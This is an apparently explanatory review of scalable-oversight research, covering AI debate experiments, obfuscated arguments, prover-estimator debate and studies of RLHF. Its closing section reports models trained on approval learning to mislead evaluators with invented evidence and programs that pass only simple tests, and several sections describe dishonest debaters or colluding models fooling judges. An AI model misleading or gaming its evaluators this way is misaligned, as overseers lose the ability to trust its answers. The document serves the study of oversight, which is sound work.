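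Holstein and colleagues tried paying people extra to solve problems themselves. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify what was in up to 30 distorted images, with an AI's suggestion for each. One group earned 6 pence per right answer. A second earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third also earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 6 pence for solving an image themselves, but the bonus applied only when the AI's confidence in its answer was low.

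| Bonus for independent answers | AI's suggestion accepted directly | Chose to solve it but gave the AI's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 17.3% | 64.3% |
| On every image | 13.0% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| Only when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 31.8% | 65.3% |

People accepted far fewer suggestions directly when there was a bonus, but some chose to solve the image themselves and then entered the AI's answer anyway. Several admitted doing this for the money. The drop in direct acceptances is therefore an overestimate of how much the bonus changed people's thinking.

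The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by only one percentage point. Holstein and colleagues call this statistically significant, but with 60 people in each group, such a small difference could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose more, from 49.9% to 57.3%, on images where people usually do better than the AI. However, people with the targeted bonus found the task more mentally demanding and finished fewer images.

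General warnings are easier to give but seem to do little. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. More specific information has worked better. Blanchard and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people got better at catching an AI's errors in three kinds of task after reading where it tended to fail. Fok and Weld give a similar example from photography. A camera's automatic exposure usually works well but often goes wrong in snow, so experienced photographers leave it on most of the time and override it in snow.

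## Does listening to two AI systems argue lead non-experts to the truth?

When Si and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim, neither argument replied to the other, so readers had to notice any contradictions themselves. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems attack each other's arguments in front of a human judge. They wanted a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly, a problem now known as scalable oversight.

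A debate goes like this:

1. Two AI systems, which can be copies of the same model, receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for example the system that said the most useful true thing.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Once trained, a system can stop after step 2 and give its answer. The hope is that training has taught it to give answers it could defend.

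Suppose two AI systems debate where a judge should go on holiday, one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it's warmer, until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one system can add nothing that could change the judge's mind. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, rather than compare every possible holiday.

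The answer depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show if this is true for a given subject.

In theory, debate can settle questions whose answers may have no short proof that a judge could check. Irving and colleagues prove that two perfect debaters can lead a fast judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP and almost certainly much more. One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose a debater claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The debater has to split the total, and says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 above 50. The opponent knows that the second figure should be 10 and challenges it, so the first debater has to split that half too. After at most seven splits, they disagree about a single number, such as whether 91 is prime, and the judge can check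 that it is 7 × 13. A claim about all the numbers up to a billion would need at most 30 splits.

The judge doesn't need to count the primes, but the opponent has to know which half is wrong. In ordinary arguments, a mistake may be spread over so many steps that neither debater can find it.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. The debaters could pick pixels that favored their side, but they couldn't show a false one. Later experiments with stories used genuine quotations similarly.

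Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge can usually ask questions. The researchers assign the answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one about half the time.

### Short arguments didn't help readers

The first experiments with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. The writers earned a bonus when their argument won. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, with access to the whole story.

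Some workers saw only the story, while others also saw short extracts that the writers had picked to support each answer. A third group saw the arguments as well. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with extracts and 71.7% with extracts and arguments. The extracts helped, but adding the arguments did not. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of workers said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

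The arguments may have failed because each writer worked alone and couldn't expose the other's mistakes. The group therefore added written counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The 16 judges were the better half of a pilot group and had up to five minutes per decision. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be due to chance.

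Judges who read arguments were also more often confidently wrong. But when the researchers changed the scoring to favor abstaining unless judges were at least 75% sure, judges gave wrong answers about 13% of the time, whether or not they read arguments.

Neither experiment included consultancy. The judges could also search the story themselves, which gave them another way to find the answer but left them less time for the arguments.

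### When the judge can't see the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions from the same collection but never let the judge read the story. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Both debaters had the full story. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the website marked as genuine. A consultant could write twice as much. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to stop.

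Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. No group judged without help, but in 91% of debates the judge began by giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right, so unaided judges would probably have done little better than guessing. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

Judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debates, with an average calibration error of 11 percentage points, compared with 17 after consultancies. Even after debates, they were overconfident when they felt most certain, and were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

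Michael and colleagues read the cases that judges got wrong. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence in the story, and in a third of them the judge had stopped too early. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants had changed by then.

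They also tried GPT-4 as the debater and consultant, still with human judges, and found no benefit from debate. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 argued poorly, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it was a dishonest consultant, compared with 74% when it was honest.

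### More persuasive debaters

The result changed when the AI debaters got better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and had another copy of the model pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. Julian Michael told Quanta Magazine that this team had made models debate well enough for results to start appearing.

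The set-up was otherwise similar. The AI systems could read the story but the judges couldn't. A program checked every quotation against the text. Debates and consultancies each had three rounds and at most 900 words. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. These judges made 953 decisions about 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. They were right 60% of the time on a separate batch of questions with no help. Letting judges question the debaters didn't improve accuracy.

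The judges tended to be underconfident after debates, but their confidence was informative. They gave 65% of their answers with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those answers were right.

Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the AI systems were, using AI judges that couldn't see the story. The judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, but less accurate as consultants did. In a smaller test, human judges did worse when weaker models debated, which fits the debate result, although the questions were different.

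This is the best evidence that competition can make persuasion useful. A consultant who gets better at choosing convincing quotations can mislead the judge more easily, but in a debate, the opponent can also get better at finding the quotation that proves another one misleading.

### Why genuine quotations matter

Without checked quotations, a debater could invent a plot in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who can't read the story would have no way to find out. Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations contributed, again with AI judges. Accuracy fell when debaters had to argue without quotations, and it was highest when they could present only quotations, because any free text made the wrong side more persuasive. Human judges seem to have relied on quotations too, as 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they mostly based their decisions on them.

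A genuine quotation can support a wrong answer. In an example from Parrish and colleagues, the question was what an alien ship was mainly concerned about. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them to bounty hunters. The writers arguing for each answer quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the right answer added that the story never mentions bounty hunters, a claim that no quotation could prove.

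In a debate, the judge has some reason to believe a claim that the story never mentions bounty hunters, because if it did, the opponent could win by quoting the passage. Michael and colleagues think this explains why their consultants quoted more per round than their debaters but left judges less accurate. A consultant has to back up every claim, while a debater's claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent doesn't refute it. As in Milgrom and Roberts's model of competing speakers, this check fails if the opponent misses the evidence.

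### People who already have a view

People have no prior opinion about a story they haven't read, but many had firm beliefs about COVID-19, the subject of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). From 650 candidates, the researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to act as judges. Each judge said whether a claim was true, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. The study ran 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and the AI systems had reference sources to cite.

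| Judges' views and type of session | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both among people with mainstream views and among sceptics. In the mainstream group, accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Among sceptics, the 4.7-point gap between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

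The consultants' effect was close to mere persuasion. Before the sessions, judges agreed with the consultant's answer 62% of the time when it was right and 39% when it was wrong. Afterwards, these figures were 84% and 63%. In signal detection terms, judges became much more willing to accept the consultant's answer (c fell from −0.01 to −0.66) but hardly better at telling whether it was right (d′ rose from 0.58 to 0.67).

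People's confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy, though they were overconfident after both. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Giving every answer a 50% chance would score 0.25, so people's stated confidence after consultancy was a worse guide to their accuracy than assuming a 50% chance every time.

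Rahman and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, with personas that matched the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These AI judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate if the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3% if they didn't. People scored 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%. It isn't clear why the personas helped. GPT-4o may also have learned many of the facts in training, so a high score doesn't measure how much the debate helped it.

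The AI judges with personas would make poor substitutes for the people they imitated. After a debate, they gave the same answer as the matching person only 66% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o did without a persona. The researchers also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges.

### A larger experiment from 2026

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in all. The claims were about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. The researchers recruited similar numbers of people with correct and incorrect general beliefs about each topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides and had no hidden text to quote from. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy.

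Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The rise with debate is statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit because people in that group began below chance. If many were guessing, asking them again would have brought their accuracy closer to 50% even without a debate. In the end, 53 of 92 people were correct after debate and 39 of 80 after consultancy, and chance could easily explain that difference.

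Here too, more confident people were right more often. Among everyone who had read a debate on the claim they judged, including people in the group experiments, 61% were right. Among those who were at least 75% confident, 74% were right. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers in a vote that gave confident answers more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy further.

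Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. These models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Few people would keep using an adviser who was wrong half the time. Consultancy may therefore be an unfairly weak opponent for debate.

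In Rahman's study, people accepted 84% of the consultant's right answers and 63% of the wrong ones. If they kept doing so, they would match the 70% accuracy they reached with debate when the consultant was right about 70% of the time, and would score about 79% when the consultant was right 90% of the time. By the same calculation, Michael's human consultants would have to be right about 86% of the time to match debate. In both cases, people would still accept many of the consultant's wrong answers.

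Michael and colleagues chose the 50% rate so that judges who trusted blindly would do no better than chance, and could improve only by telling right answers from wrong ones. They describe consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. If raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training may only make the model sound truthful. Nobody would then know how often the model was right, and its accuracy on questions people can check might be a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest.

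This is a good reason to use consultancy as a stress test, but it doesn't justify treating debate's ten-point lead as the amount people would gain by replacing an ordinary AI assistant with two debaters.

A consultancy judge also hears the case for only one answer. The fairer comparison is with two consultants who argue for opposite answers but never respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) included this comparison, using an AI judge and debaters trained against copies of themselves:

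| | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants, one for each answer | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by nine points on both sets of questions. Adding a second consultant removed almost all of that lead on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones. Most of the benefit came from hearing both sides, and the debaters' replies to each other mattered mainly on the harder questions. Human judges might respond differently. They may find it harder to compare two separate arguments, or be more likely to notice when one side fails to answer the other.

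Khan's judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% with no help, so debate's advantage doesn't come only from comparing it with consultancy. But the judges with no help also had no quotations, so this comparison doesn't show whether the arguments helped. Parrish's readers did no better with arguments than with extracts alone, and Khan's AI judges did best with quotations and no arguments. Giving people the debaters' quotations without the arguments would show whether the debate itself helps them or mainly serves to find the right evidence.

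### Hidden stories and disputed facts

Debate has worked best for people when the answer was in a text they couldn't see and both sides could quote from it reliably. Judges were right 84% of the time in Michael's experiment and 88% in Khan's, not far below the roughly 90% that people score when they can read the whole story. In both experiments the judges had practice or training, and the debaters had more information than the judges, not more skill.

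After a debate, people judged 70% of disputed or unfamiliar claims correctly in Rahman's experiment and 58% in Carro's. In Rahman's, debate helped people with mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19 by about the same amount, so firm beliefs didn't stop it from working.

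## What decides whether a debate helps the judge?

The judges in Michael's and Khan's studies lacked only access to the story. Supervising a very capable AI system is harder because a person may see all the evidence and still not understand it. For this reason, researchers have also tested debate with judges who lack a relevant skill.

### Judging code without being able to program

In 2024, researchers at New York University asked people who couldn't program to judge debates about code. Each judge saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was right. One program counted the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I". For the text "Hello world", the two options were 0 and 1. The judges heard either a debate between two AI models or a single consultant, and could use a search engine.

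*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports two pilots with the same five judges. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo argued about easy programs, and judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and all 10 consultancies. In the second, Claude 3 Opus argued about harder programs, and judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and 9 of 10 consultancies.

The researchers don't count this as evidence against debate. The experiment needed consultants that could fool a non-programmer, and these couldn't. The consultant assigned to defend the answer 1 claimed that "Hello world" met the program's condition in an abstract, metaphorical way, and the judge noticed that it gave no solid evidence. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy programs it sometimes switched to the right answer. On harder programs, the models arguing for the right answer also made too many mistakes.

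Some judges also worked through the program by hand, so they may not have lacked the skill after all. They hardly used the search engine, although a dishonest model could have invented rules for the programming language that they could check only by searching. The researchers dropped the project in that form. Their experience suggests that a study of this kind can't show whether debate would protect judges unless a single dishonest adviser can mislead them.

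### When nothing is hidden from the judge

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI models as judges to avoid the cost of human ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated nine sets of questions, and the judges were equally strong or weaker models. All of these models are now old.

Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions. It also beat the more demanding baseline of a judge answering alone when the answer was in an article that the judge couldn't see, though it didn't help as much as showing the judge the article. When the questions tested mathematics, logic or general knowledge and nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

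Kenton and colleagues also let the model choose which answer to defend, as an ordinary AI assistant does. A consultant arguing alone convinced the judge about as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right, so it persuaded the judge without helping the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding an opponent made the judge slightly less accurate when the model's choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

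Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges did poorly partly because they were trained to answer questions rather than judge arguments. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why debate helps only some judges.

### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a more specific answer. In their version of debate, nobody has to defend an answer they think is wrong. One AI model, the proposer, solves a problem. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. After a round of rebuttals, a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy used for comparison, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. In both setups, the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed solution.

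The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of colours into another. A computer can check solutions to both, so the researchers knew which were right.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which combines two F1 scores. One measures how well the judge picks out correct solutions, and the other how well the judge picks out wrong ones. Each uses the same formula:

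F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts them all. For correct solutions, the judge has 60 hits, no misses and 40 false alarms, so F1 is 120/160, or 0.75. The judge catches none of the wrong solutions, so F1 for those is zero. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.375, even though the judge is right 60% of the time. A judge who accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 20% of the wrong ones has a macro-F1 of 0.85.

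Macro-F1 depends on how strict the judge is as well as on discrimination. In the earlier example of 100 claims, persuasive explanations hardly changed d′, but they would lower macro-F1 from 0.65 to 0.59. A critic could therefore raise a lenient judge's macro-F1 just by making the judge stricter.

The table shows how much debate improved on consultancy and how often judges checked the solution themselves. The second measure comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.

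| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

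The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so the three clear gains run from about 7 to 16 points. The last two differences could easily be due to chance.

Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Since they rejected few additional correct solutions, they had become better at distinguishing correct solutions from wrong ones rather than just stricter.

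### Claims to check and testimony to summarise

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic had a usable advantage over the judge, which depends on two conditions.

The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings where debate had no effect, the critic was about as good at this as a judge who saw only the problem and the solution, so it could add little to the judge's own assessment. All five of the stronger models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough for debate to help.

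The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them as testimony. If a critic says that a program fails when a list is empty, the judge can work through the program with an empty list and see what happens. A judge can also skip this check, note that one expert approves of the program and another has doubts, and pick a side. The gpt-oss judge did this more often once it had heard a critic, and checked far fewer solutions for itself. Levett and Kovera's jurors made a similar mistake when they reacted to the presence of an opposing expert rather than to what the expert said about the study.

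In the three successful pairings, a judge who had heard the critic scored within three points of the critic, so a judge who copied the critic would have done about as well. The transcripts suggest that these judges did check, but they never faced a critic with a reason to mislead them. The experiment is good evidence that a weaker model can use an honest second opinion, but it provides much less evidence about whether that model could resist a dishonest one.

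The rebuttals made no measurable difference. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. In the programming tasks, adding a second consultant who solved the problem independently didn't help judges as much as debate did, so the benefit seems to come from having someone examine the solution, not from having more text to read.

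Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The two conditions always held or failed together, so it is unclear which matters more. Debate helped the most capable pairings, so general ability might explain the whole pattern. In an earlier experiment, from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found no meaningful benefit when smaller models such as GPT-5-mini debated in front of even weaker ones.

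No humans judged these debates, and Carro and colleagues' results suggest that findings from AI judges may not carry over to people.

### People who check and become surer of a wrong answer

A person can also set out to check an AI's answer and end up collecting support for it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

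Participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all its answers without reading them would have done slightly better than people who spent about 16 hours on research.

People learned something from the research, because their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose more when it was right than when it was wrong, but it rose in both cases. One participant found nothing that disputed the AI's answer and concluded that it must be correct. That reasoning works only if a search would probably turn up a contradiction when the answer is wrong, and a beginner reading about surgery for 20 minutes may easily miss one. On the problems GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

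Recchia and colleagues also tried something closer to debate in a preliminary experiment, where 192 people answered hard questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was no better than the model.

These results cast some doubt on an encouraging experiment from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On factual questions, people were right more often when they had asked the model less, and most often when they had asked it nothing. They may have answered the questions they knew and simply accepted the model's answers to the rest, in which case their higher scores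 don't show that they could catch the model's mistakes. But people may also ask more about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.

In Khan's debates, the judge didn't know which answer the AI would have given if asked directly. A real supervisor often will know, because the AI will already have answered. Debate might work less well for a supervisor who starts out expecting the AI to be right, and few experiments have tested this.

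### One false step among a thousand

Even a careful judge and an honest, skilled opponent may be unable to find the flaw in an argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems. Dishonest debaters could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

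Suppose a debater wants to defend the false claim that a bridge is safe. The debater picks a statement, A, that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, the bridge is safe.

Together these would prove that the bridge is safe. Since it isn't, exactly one of them is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true. (Logicians count an "if" claim as true whenever its condition is false.) The opponent knows that one claim must be wrong but has to work out whether A is true to say which, and that may be harder than the original question. By choosing further statements carefully, the debater can split each claim into two so that there is still only one false claim. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and the false one could be any of them.

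If one of an argument's 1,024 claims is false and the judge has time to check 20, the chance of finding the false one is about 2%. A judge who initially saw a 50% chance of a mistake, and found none in those 20, should still put the chance at 49.5%. The opponent can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest opponent could say the same about an argument whose 1,024 claims are all true, and the judge would see almost the same thing in both cases.

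In the earlier debate about counting primes, the opponent always knew which half of the range contained the error. The opponent can lose that advantage when the debate is about whether a single large number is prime. Computers can quickly show that a large number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who says the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. To identify the false claim, the opponent would need to know which range contains a factor. Nobody is known to have found a factor of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a test of code-breaking.

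Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a judge, because the honest side could explain why a mistake in its own, much simpler proof would be easy to find. The physics debates worried them more, because honest and dishonest arguments there looked alike. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they studied.

Honest debaters can't always keep their arguments short enough to avoid the problem. A physicist may recognise the right approach from long experience but need hundreds of steps to explain it in a way that a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single mistake, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless it contains many mistakes.

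### Asking for probabilities instead of the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules that favour robust arguments. Their two debaters have different jobs:

1. The prover answers a question and splits the argument for it into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
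4. They repeat the process with that claim, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

The prover earns points for correctly identifying errors in the estimates, with more points for bigger errors, so the estimator no longer has to find the mistakes.

Suppose an argument has ten claims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can assign each claim a 90% chance of being true and assign no chance to all ten being true. If the prover picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, the prover gains 10 points when the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 90 when it is false. On average, the prover gains nothing from the obfuscated argument.

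Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover to small gains like this, on average, without vastly more computing power than the prover has. But the computing power the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so the prover has to split arguments into only a few claims at a time.

They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only under two assumptions. The prover must know whether each smaller claim is true, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and each of those 40 has a 1% chance of being wrong. On average, 0.4 of them are wrong. The majority disappears only if at least ten are wrong, and the chance of that is at most 4%. A chain of 40 steps that must all be true is much more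 fragile, because the same 1% doubt about each step could add up to as much as a 40% chance that the conclusion fails.

Many mathematical proofs resemble the chain. If an honest prover has only an unstable argument, the estimator can defeat it by casting a little doubt on every step, so the judge rejects a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the rules still protect against false claims. They suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical parts in Lean and reserve this kind of debate for less exact evidence.

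The guarantees apply to average results over many debates, so the wrong side can still win a particular one. They also depend on sound human judgment at the last step, and protecting the method against systematic human errors remains an open problem. The work is theoretical, and a July 2026 version corrects a faulty definition of stability that had led to an error in the main theorem.

### Letting the experts settle their disagreement

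Debaters usually have to defend their assigned answer even after the other side has shown it is wrong. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let debaters switch answers. Two AI models that gave different answers to a question read each other's reasoning and look for the crux, the point on which their disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other one. After at most five rounds, a weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

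Jiang and colleagues tried this on 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions that one of the two models had answered correctly. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the small model Gemma-3-4B.

| How the judge decided | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| After the models tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
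| The better of the two models, with no judge | 64.6% |

The new method beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. But the two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, whether it was right or wrong. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often the models agreed on the right answer. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an agreement trap, and the judge almost never rejected the answer in these cases.

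Judges who could have caught such mistakes gained less from the method. With one pair of models, the weakest judges were 6.3 percentage points more accurate with the method than after a debate, while two stronger groups were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from the conflict between debaters, which a consensus hides.

Pressure to agree can also make a group less accurate. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discuss it until they agreed. They first gave some of the copies a false belief about the subject. The discussion lowered the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%. Accuracy fell even when two of the three copies had started with the correct belief, from 93% to 82%.

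Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honestly looking for the right answer. They say that dishonest models would be about as dangerous in a debate, but a debater at least has a reason to expose the other side's false claims. Two models trying to mislead the judge could agree on a false answer, and a judge like GPT-4o-mini would almost certainly accept it.

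## How can models be trained to write explanations people can check?

Whether a model misleads a judge depends partly on what its training rewarded. Developers commonly train chatbots with RLHF, which works like this:

1. People rate or compare the model's answers.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these ratings.
3. The chatbot answers many more questions, and training makes it more likely to write the kind of answer that the reward model scores highly.

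The ratings depend on whether an answer looks right to the rater, so a model can raise its score without giving more correct answers. If p is the share of answers that are correct, and H and F are the shares of correct and wrong answers that raters accept, then

approval = p × H + (1 − p) × F

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters accept 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Raters then accept 60% of all answers. If the model improves until 60% of its answers are correct, overall acceptance rises to 64%. If accuracy stays at 50% but the model learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that raters accept 60% of them, overall acceptance rises to 70%.

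Suppose raters approve correct answers at rate H and wrong answers at rate F. Replacing a wrong answer with a correct one then raises expected approval by only H − F. If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, H and F are equal, and becoming more accurate doesn't raise the model's expected approval.

### What happened when researchers rewarded approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. In the other, a model wrote programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own examples.

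For the reading questions, the researchers tried a general reward model based on the public's comparisons of chatbots and a task-specific one based on judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on whether each program passed its two easiest tests, because people usually wrote only two or three simple tests themselves.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
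|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They spent at least as long on each judgment as before, so they hadn't become lazier.

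The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed the simple tests people tended to write. One program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the tests that came with the problem. The programs were also harder to read, so people relied more on testing them and less on understanding them.

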